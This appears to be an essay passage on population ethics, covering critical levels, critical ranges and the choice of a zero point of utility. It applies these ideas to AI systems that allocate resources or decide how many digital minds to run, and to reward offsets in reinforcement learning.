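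Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, prove that a critical band is equivalent to a single critical level combined with a threshold. Let the band run from $\alpha - \beta$ to $\alpha + \beta$, and let the populations have $n$ and $m$ people. Moving the critical level from $\alpha$ to either end of the band changes the difference between their scores by $\beta\,|n - m|$. One population is therefore at least as good as the other at every level in the band exactly when its lead at $\alpha$ is at least

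$$\beta\,|n - m|.$$

For illustration, the survey range can serve as a critical band. Its midpoint is 3.305 and it extends 2.745 in each direction, so when the sizes differ by 500, a population needs a lead of 1,372.5 to rank higher. The 1,500 people at 6.8 lead the 1,000 at 7 by 1,547.5, which is enough. The 1,500 at 6 lead the same 1,000 by only 347.5, so those two populations are incomparable.

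These verdicts match the earlier ones but mean something different. When the neutral level is uncertain, one of the two populations has the greater total and further evidence could show which, whereas incomparable populations have no such ranking to discover.

A threshold can leave some populations unranked when their scores are close. Bossert and colleagues motivate this by noting that people who exist in only one population have no counterparts in the other. They also propose rules whose threshold does not grow with the difference in population size.

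### Lives that are neither good, bad nor neutral

If the neutral level is a single point, an interval of critical levels must include levels at which lives are good or bad for the people living them. Adding some good lives then does not improve an outcome, or adding some bad lives does not make it worse.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson avoids this by proposing a fourth category, undistinguished lives, which are neither good, bad nor neutral for the people who live them. Any improvement to a neutral life makes it good, but a slightly improved undistinguished life may still be undistinguished. If the critical range is the range of undistinguished levels, adding a life makes an outcome better exactly when the life is good for the person living it, and worse exactly when it is bad.

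The category also makes the repugnant conclusion easier to accept. The conclusion is troubling partly because lives barely worth living seem close to bad lives. If a wide range of undistinguished lives separates good lives from bad ones, even the worst good life is much better than any bad life.

However, the category conflicts with using a neutral life as the reference point. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley defines such lives as incomparable with whatever standard separates good lives from bad ones. If all lives are comparable with one another, that standard cannot be a life, so it cannot be an empty life or one that is neutral at every moment. Supporters of the category must then either compare lives with non-existence or accept that some lives are incomparable with others. Gustafsson accepts incomparable lives by allowing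 a range of undistinguished levels for moments as well as for whole lives, so a life lengthened by an undistinguished moment is incomparable with the original.

### Added lives that cancel gains and losses

Ranges of critical levels have a strange consequence that Broome noticed and Thornley develops. Suppose the critical range runs from 0 to 4 and Ann lives alone at 20. We then lower her utility to 19 and add Bob at 2. Ann is worse off and Bob's addition is supposed to be neutral, so the change seems bad. But the score rises from 20 to 21 if the critical level is 0 and falls from 16 to 13 if it is 4, so the two outcomes are incomparable.

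Adding enough people can keep an outcome from ranking as worse, however much an existing person loses. Suppose that Ann alone exists at utility 20. In a second outcome, her utility is −100 and 61 other people exist at 2. With a critical level of 0, the second outcome scores 22 and the first scores 20. With a critical level of 4, the second scores −226 and the first scores 16. The second outcome is not worse overall because it scores higher at one of the levels in the range.

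Mere uncertainty about the neutral level does not have this effect. If the neutral level were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, the expected total would be 18 for Ann alone at 20, and −102 for Ann at −100 with the 61 others. The outcome in which Ann suffers has the higher total only if the neutral level is below about 0.03. Critical-range utilitarianism lets this small part of the range block the ranking, although Ann alone has a much higher total at nearly every other level.

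The added lives can even be empty. Suppose the range runs from −2 to 2 and an empty life has a utility of 0. Ten people at 100 are clearly better than ten people at −100. But if we add 1,001 people in lifelong comas to the happy population, the enlarged population scores 980 − 2,002 = −1,022 at a critical level of 2, while the miserable population scores −1,020. The enlarged population is therefore not better than the miserable one.

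Thornley shows that moving the range does not help. Wherever it is, some lives inside it contain a little happiness and nothing bad, or a little suffering and nothing good, and enough of these lives will have the same effect. Wlodek Rabinowicz, Johann Frick and Gustafsson accept this consequence. They can say that incomparability differs from equality, so there is no reason to expect earlier rankings to stay the same when incomparable lives are added. This explains how the verdicts are possible, but it hardly makes the coma case more acceptable.

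Small differences in utility also matter a great deal at the edge of the range. If the top of the range is 4, one person at 4.01 is not worse than any number of people at 3.99, because at a critical level of 4 only the person at 4.01 contributes a positive amount. A single critical level of 4 has the stronger implication that one person at 4.01 is better than any number at 3.99, so using a range makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it.

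Thornley instead makes the exchange rate between good and bad things in a life imprecise. Suppose, for example, that offsetting one unit of pain takes somewhere between one and two units of pleasure, and no exact amount is correct. A life with 3 units of pleasure and 2 of pain then has a value of 1 at one extreme and −1 at the other, so it is incomparable with an empty life. A life with only pleasure is good at every rate. An empty life has a value of zero at every rate, so it again sets the neutral level, and adding lives spent in a coma doesn't cancel the value of other lives. Adding many mixed lives still could, but those lives contain substantial goods and bads.

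### An argument from risky choices

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) argues that outcomes cannot be incomparable in this way. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears 2024) gives a simple example in which a fair coin decides who will exist. The table adds a small improvement for Ann to this example. The critical range again runs from 0 to 4.

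| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven lottery | Ann, Bob and Cat at 2 | Ann at 2 |
| Even lottery | Ann at 2.1, Bob at 2 | Ann and Cat at 2 |

The argument has four premises. Under **Personal Good**, if everyone has the same chance of existing in two lotteries, and one lottery gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, that lottery is better. Under **Negative Dominance**, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is at least as good as some possible outcome of the second. **Small Improvements** implies that some slight change to one person's life leaves incomparable outcomes incomparable. **Richness** ensures that the populations and lotteries in the argument are available for comparison.

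1. Ann is certain to exist in both lotteries, and Bob and Cat each have an even chance. Bob and Cat have the same prospects either way, but Ann may get 2.1 in the even lottery and always gets 2 in the uneven one. By Personal Good, the even lottery is better.
2. The even lottery always produces two people, and the uneven lottery produces three or one. Since adding a person at 2 gives an incomparable outcome, and the improvement of 0.1 is too small to change this, each outcome of the even lottery is incomparable with each outcome of the uneven one.
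3. By Negative Dominance, the even lottery is not better, which contradicts step 1.

A single critical level avoids the contradiction. If the level is below 2, two people are better than one, and if it is above 2, two people are better than three. At exactly 2, Ann's extra 0.1 makes the even lottery's first outcome better than both outcomes of the uneven lottery.

A defender of ranges could reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians do, because the principle depends only on each person's prospects taken separately, regardless of how equal the outcomes will be. But that objection does not concern incomparability, and here Ann's prospects improve while nobody else's get worse.

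Rejecting Negative Dominance is more promising. A defender can compare the lotteries at each critical level $c$ separately. The expected score is $4 - 2c$ for the uneven lottery and $4.05 - 2c$ for the even one, so the even lottery is better by 0.05 at every level. Lederman and colleagues show that, given basic axioms, Personal Good and a version of expected utility theory allowing incomparability lead to rules that compare lotteries this way. Adding Negative Dominance leaves only rules with a single critical level. Gustafsson's rule for risky choices satisfies Personal Good and violates Negative Dominance.

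Tarsney and colleagues describe a weaker principle that such a defender can keep. It requires that, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the better lottery is better than some outcome of the other. The even lottery meets this requirement because, at every critical level, one of its outcomes is better than one of the uneven lottery's, though which outcomes these are depends on the level. The weaker principle suits people who think it is indeterminate which critical level is correct. It is less natural for those who think there is no ranking between the outcomes, and several philosophers who hold that view accept principles even stronger than Negative Dominance.

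Defenders of critical ranges have independent grounds for doubting Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that, when preferences are incomplete, it conflicts with the standard axiom of Independence, under which combining two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions does not change their ranking. Lederman develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence, but defenders of ranges can reject Negative Dominance instead. The argument therefore does not refute critical ranges, but their defenders must give up an attractive principle about risk.

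### Anchoring the endpoints

Each endpoint of a range of critical levels needs an anchor, just as a single critical level does. So although a range is less precise than a single level, it doesn't require less information about well-being.

If zero is arbitrary, adding a constant to every utility can move a person out of a fixed range, just as it can move them across a fixed critical level. A range satisfies information invariance under full comparability only if it stays the same whenever each utility $u$ becomes $a + b\,u$. The only such range is the entire scale, from minus infinity to plus infinity. Lederman and colleagues mention this limiting case, in which populations of different sizes are never comparable. It doesn't require a meaningful zero, but it implies that even adding a life of unrelieved torment doesn't make an outcome worse.

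A neutral norm and a common unit are not enough for a limited range either, because changing the unit moves every endpoint that is not at zero. A limited range therefore requires more information than total utilitarianism does, and as much as a critical level above neutrality. One can supply this information by choosing a kind of life for each endpoint and assigning it the same number for everyone. Describing the range as a critical level with a threshold does not reduce the information required, since one must then specify both a level and a distance.

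Nebel answers the invariance argument by saying that a critical level is a quality of life, not a bare number. This answer also works for ranges, but the rule must then single out two qualities of life instead of one.

Someone who accepts total utilitarianism and is unsure only about which lives are neutral doesn't always need an exact neutral level to rank populations. The 1,000 people at 7 rank above the 1,500 at 4 as long as a life at −2, which is below the bottom of the survey scale, would be worse than neutral. The 1,500 people at 6.8 rank above the 1,000 at 7 as long as a life at 6.4 is better than neutral. Both conditions compare two kinds of life, and they remain true on any scale. The 1,500 people at 6 rank above the 1,000 at 7 if a life at 4 is better than neutral, but the survey estimates differ on whether it is.

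## AI systems whose decisions change how many beings exist

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of software that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money in a health system. This software has to trade off the length, quality and fertility of many people's lives, so questions about who should exist apply to it. A system that plans farm production likewise affects how many animals live. One that allocates computing hardware might someday affect the number of digital minds, which are AI systems whose welfare may matter morally. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes such minds as still largely hypothetical.

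These systems need a neutral or critical level only if they rank outcomes by total or critical-level utilitarianism. A system that carries out instructions or ranks outcomes by average welfare does not need one, although averaging has the problems described earlier.

A total utilitarian system doesn't need a meaningful neutral utility level if it cannot affect who exists. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) advise engineers who design water or traffic systems to decide which comparisons between agents are justified before choosing a rule. They warn that designers often assume full comparability without noticing. Their procedure allows designers to sum utilities when only gains and losses are comparable between agents, but it assumes a fixed set of agents. A designer who used the same sum in a system that also decides how many agents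 will exist would need to know which utility level is neutral and count it as zero.

Deaths raise the same issue if a system adds up welfare year by year instead of life by life, because the neutral level then determines whether losing a year of life counts as bad, and how bad.

### Why choices do not reveal a zero

Developers can estimate utilities from choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions, drawn from a set of 500, and asked which state of the world they would prefer. They then fitted a mean utility $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ to each description. To predict how often a model will choose $x$ over $y$, the method divides the gap between the two means by their combined spread:

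$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

The standard normal distribution function, $\Phi$, then turns $z$ into a probability. If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the probability is $\Phi(0.8)$, or about 79%. Adding 5 to both means changes neither their difference nor the probability. Because adding any constant to every mean leaves every predicted choice unchanged, choice data cannot determine which constant is right. The unit is arbitrary too, since multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged.

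The missing zero doesn't matter when each score belongs to a whole outcome, because a model's fitted scores then rank populations of different sizes directly. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated the rates at which models trade lives in one country for lives in another, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. This rate doesn't depend on the zero either, because adding a constant to every score changes both sides equally.

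A designer who wanted a system to decide how many beings to create might well fit a score to each life or experience and then add the scores over all the beings in an outcome. Mazeika and colleagues do not do this. The problem with this method is that the arbitrary constant in the scores would count once for every being.

### How many digital minds to run

Suppose a system can use a fixed stock of hardware to run either 1,000 digital minds with a utility of 6 each or 2,000 with a utility of 4 each. All the minds would live equally long, and their utilities are on a common scale. If the system maximizes total utility, it runs the 2,000 minds, because their total is 8,000 rather than 6,000. If we subtract 3 from every score, the total is 3,000 for the 1,000 minds and 2,000 for the 2,000 minds, so the system runs the 1,000. The totals are equal if we subtract 2, so a total utilitarian should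 prefer the 2,000 minds if the neutral level on the original scale is below 2 and the 1,000 if it is above 2.

A system that can choose any number of minds is even more sensitive to the zero. Suppose that each mind's score falls steadily as more minds share the hardware, so that $n$ minds each live at $8 - n/500$. This gives 6 for 1,000 minds and 4 for 2,000, as before. With the neutral level at $N$, the total is

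$$n\left(8 - \frac{n}{500} - N\right),$$

which is greatest when $n = 250(8 - N)$.

| Neutral level | Total for 1,000 minds at 6 | Total for 2,000 minds at 4 | Best number of minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 8 | −2,000 | −8,000 | 0 |

Each one-point rise in the neutral level reduces the number of minds in the best plan by 250. Scores fitted to choices between individual lives are compatible with every row of the table, so if the designer simply adds them up, the software's default zero point determines how many minds exist. Under critical-level utilitarianism, the same calculation applies with the critical level in place of $N$.

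### The parallel in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to make the sum as large as possible. Developers often estimate the rewards from people's choices between short segments of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly all such work assumes that the probability of choosing a segment depends on the difference between the two segments' summed rewards. If the segments are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change this difference, so developers cannot infer the constant from the choices.

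Adding a constant to each step's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best if every run of the task, or episode, has the same length, but it can if the agent affects the length. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that must cross a grid to reach a goal and receives −1 for each step. Reaching the goal in three steps earns −3, while wandering for ten steps earns −10. If we add 2 to each step's reward, these totals become 3 and 10, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Adding $c$ per step changes the difference between the totals for episodes of $n$ and $m$ steps by $c(n - m)$, just as adding $c$ to every person's utility changes the difference between the totals for populations of $n$ and $m$ people.

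This problem also arises in practice. Knox and colleagues report that the usual method performed very badly in grid tasks of varying length unless they corrected for it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a solution that treats a finished task as continuing forever in a state where every step earns zero. By assigning zero to those steps, the designer in effect states an anchor. A step of wandering that earns −1 is then worse than a step after the end, and adding 2 to the wandering step alone would make it better.

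A designer of a reward function may put zero wherever it produces the intended behaviour, but a neutral level is supposed to reflect how good a life is for the being that lives it. One could try to learn this level by asking people to choose between populations of different sizes. If they judged 1,000 minds at utility 6 and 2,000 minds at utility 4 to be equally good, summing utilities would match their judgement only if zero were set at 2. But this would reveal the critical level they accept, which may be above the level at which a life is neutral.

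Learning from people also does not resolve the ethical conflicts. Population ethicists have proved that no complete ranking satisfies all of several attractive principles, and Eckersley argues that these theorems still apply to a system that learns a complete ranking from human feedback. People's own choices between pairs of outcomes reflect the same conflicts.

### Searching for a zero in language models

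The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones in language models. Williams describes the method in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). The researchers put pairs of conversation transcripts into a model's context as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They fitted utilities to the answers and used another technique to locate the zero point.

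The Center for AI Safety's scores for different kinds of conversation run from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for users' attempts to break through a model's safeguards. Legal work scores +0.13, and handling nonsensical input scores −0.04. Ten of the listed kinds have negative scores, five of them within 0.4 of zero. Lowering the zero point by 0.4 would make those five scores positive, and a system that added up the scores would then favour more of those conversations instead of fewer.

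The researchers also gave models a tool for ending conversations, and models used it more often in conversations with lower scores. Williams notes that this correlation was much stronger in some models than in others. Models may have learned which requests are inappropriate, which could explain both why they end such conversations and why they report being less happy with them. In any case, the correlation cannot confirm where zero lies, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. A change in behaviour at the proposed zero would be better evidence, for example if models prolonged conversations just above it and ended those just below. Williams points out that the researchers did not test whether models try to prolong good experiences.

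Williams doubts that the scores measure anything like pleasure and displeasure, since they could instead reflect preferences or value judgements. Neuroscientists also don't yet know whether pleasantness and unpleasantness lie on one scale with a zero in the middle or on two separate scales. If there are two, a state could be high on both, and judging whether it is good overall would require deciding how to weigh them. Williams describes a study in which Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to navigate a maze and found that its internal activity for good and bad results pointed in nearly opposite directions, which suggests a single scale. But they measured each direction as a difference from the average of other runs, so it shows which way is better and not where neutrality lies.

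Other tests of preferences in language models have had mixed results. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with how they moved through a virtual environment and which conversation topics they chose. The measures often agreed, but they agreed less in some models and conditions, and Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare at all. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same kind of fitted utilities and told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. It reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

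### Beings of different kinds

When a decision affects several kinds of being, each kind may have its own arbitrary constant. If $a_k$ is the constant for kind $k$, and two outcomes contain $n_k$ and $m_k$ beings of that kind, the constants change the difference between the totals by

$$\sum_k a_k(n_k - m_k).$$

Equal population sizes no longer remove the problem. A population of 1,000 humans at 6 ranks above one of 1,000 digital minds at 5, but adding 2 to the digital minds' scores alone reverses the ranking, as it did for Ann and Bob. A constant added to the scores of one kind of being cancels out only if both outcomes contain the same number of that kind.

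A shared neutral level is easiest to defend if one theory of well-being covers every kind of being. On plain hedonism, a life with no pleasure or pain is neutral for a human, a hen or a digital mind. Determining which actual lives are better than neutral is harder, because hens cannot answer life-satisfaction surveys and a language model's answers may imitate human ones.

A common unit is even harder to establish. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that an agent's choices determine its utilities except for the zero point and the unit, so comparing different minds requires additional information. Some methods supply a common scale by giving every agent's preferences equal influence. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a psychologically complex mind.

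Assigning the number one to every excellent life faces a similar objection. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could free digital minds from boredom and tolerance, which limit human pleasure, and perhaps give them pleasures more intense than any human can feel. If we assign one to both the best human lives and the best digital lives, we assume that they are equally good. If we instead measure both in human units, a few digital minds could outweigh a large human population. Many experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare could emerge within ten years of the first digital mind.

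Even the number of digital minds may be unclear. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. They also expect that economic pressure could lead companies to delete minds often and replace them with newer ones, producing a great many short lives. Under critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 1, ten successive minds with a utility of 2 each contribute 10 in total if they are separate persons, but 19 if they are stages of one person with a utility of 20. Total utilitarianism gives 20 either way, if a neutral life has a utility of zero.

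### What a designer can do

The most direct option is to state a neutral level and justify it. The system can then rank every pair of outcomes, and outsiders can check the assumption and dispute it. However, an error biases every decision that changes population size in the same direction. If the neutral level is set 1 point too low, a plan that creates 1,000 additional minds looks 1,000 points better than it is. Using a critical level above neutrality also requires a meaningful unit of utility. Even with a neutral level, designers must still choose which principle to use. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build an explicit choice among the conflicting ethical principles into an AI system without more certainty or political agreement.

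A system can instead report the switching level, which is the neutral level at which the ranking of two options changes. In the hardware example, it would report that the 2,000 minds are better if a life at 2 is worth living, and the 1,000 are better if it is not. This report is easy to produce and makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to decide whether a life at 2 is worth living. The report is also useful only if it describes what such a life is like, which may be impossible for a digital mind. If a plan changes the numbers of both humans and digital minds, there is no single switching level, because the ranking depends on a combination of two neutral levels.

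The system could instead act only on rankings that hold across a range of neutral levels. This resembles Eckersley's proposal that AI systems use partial rankings, which leave some outcomes incomparable. Eckersley cites Broome's theory of a vague neutral level as an example. If the range is 0 to 1, the system runs 2,000 minds, and if it is 3 to 5, it runs 1,000. If it is 1 to 3, the system has no ranking to act on. A wider range leaves the system without a ranking more often, and refusing to act also affects how many beings exist.

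Treating unranked options as equally acceptable can lead to a clearly worse outcome. Suppose the range is 1 to 3 and the system plans to run 1,000 minds at 6. It changes the plan to 2,000 minds at 4, then to the original 1,000 minds at 5.9. Both changes are permissible because their switching levels, 2 and 2.1, fall within the range. Yet all 1,000 minds are worse off than under the first plan. The system can avoid this by refusing any option that ranks below one it has already rejected, but it must then keep a record of the options it rejects.

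Finally, a system can leave the unsettled choices to people. This lets people make the contested ethical judgement, but it takes time, and they still need a view about which lives are neutral. Eckersley warns that humans often miss important ethical principles, can make a series of decisions that ends badly, and may not question a decision tool enough. If the tool shows them only totals of 6,000 and 8,000, they may approve the option with the larger total without realizing that the ranking depends on where someone set the zero. They need to see the switching level and a description of the lives near it before they choose.
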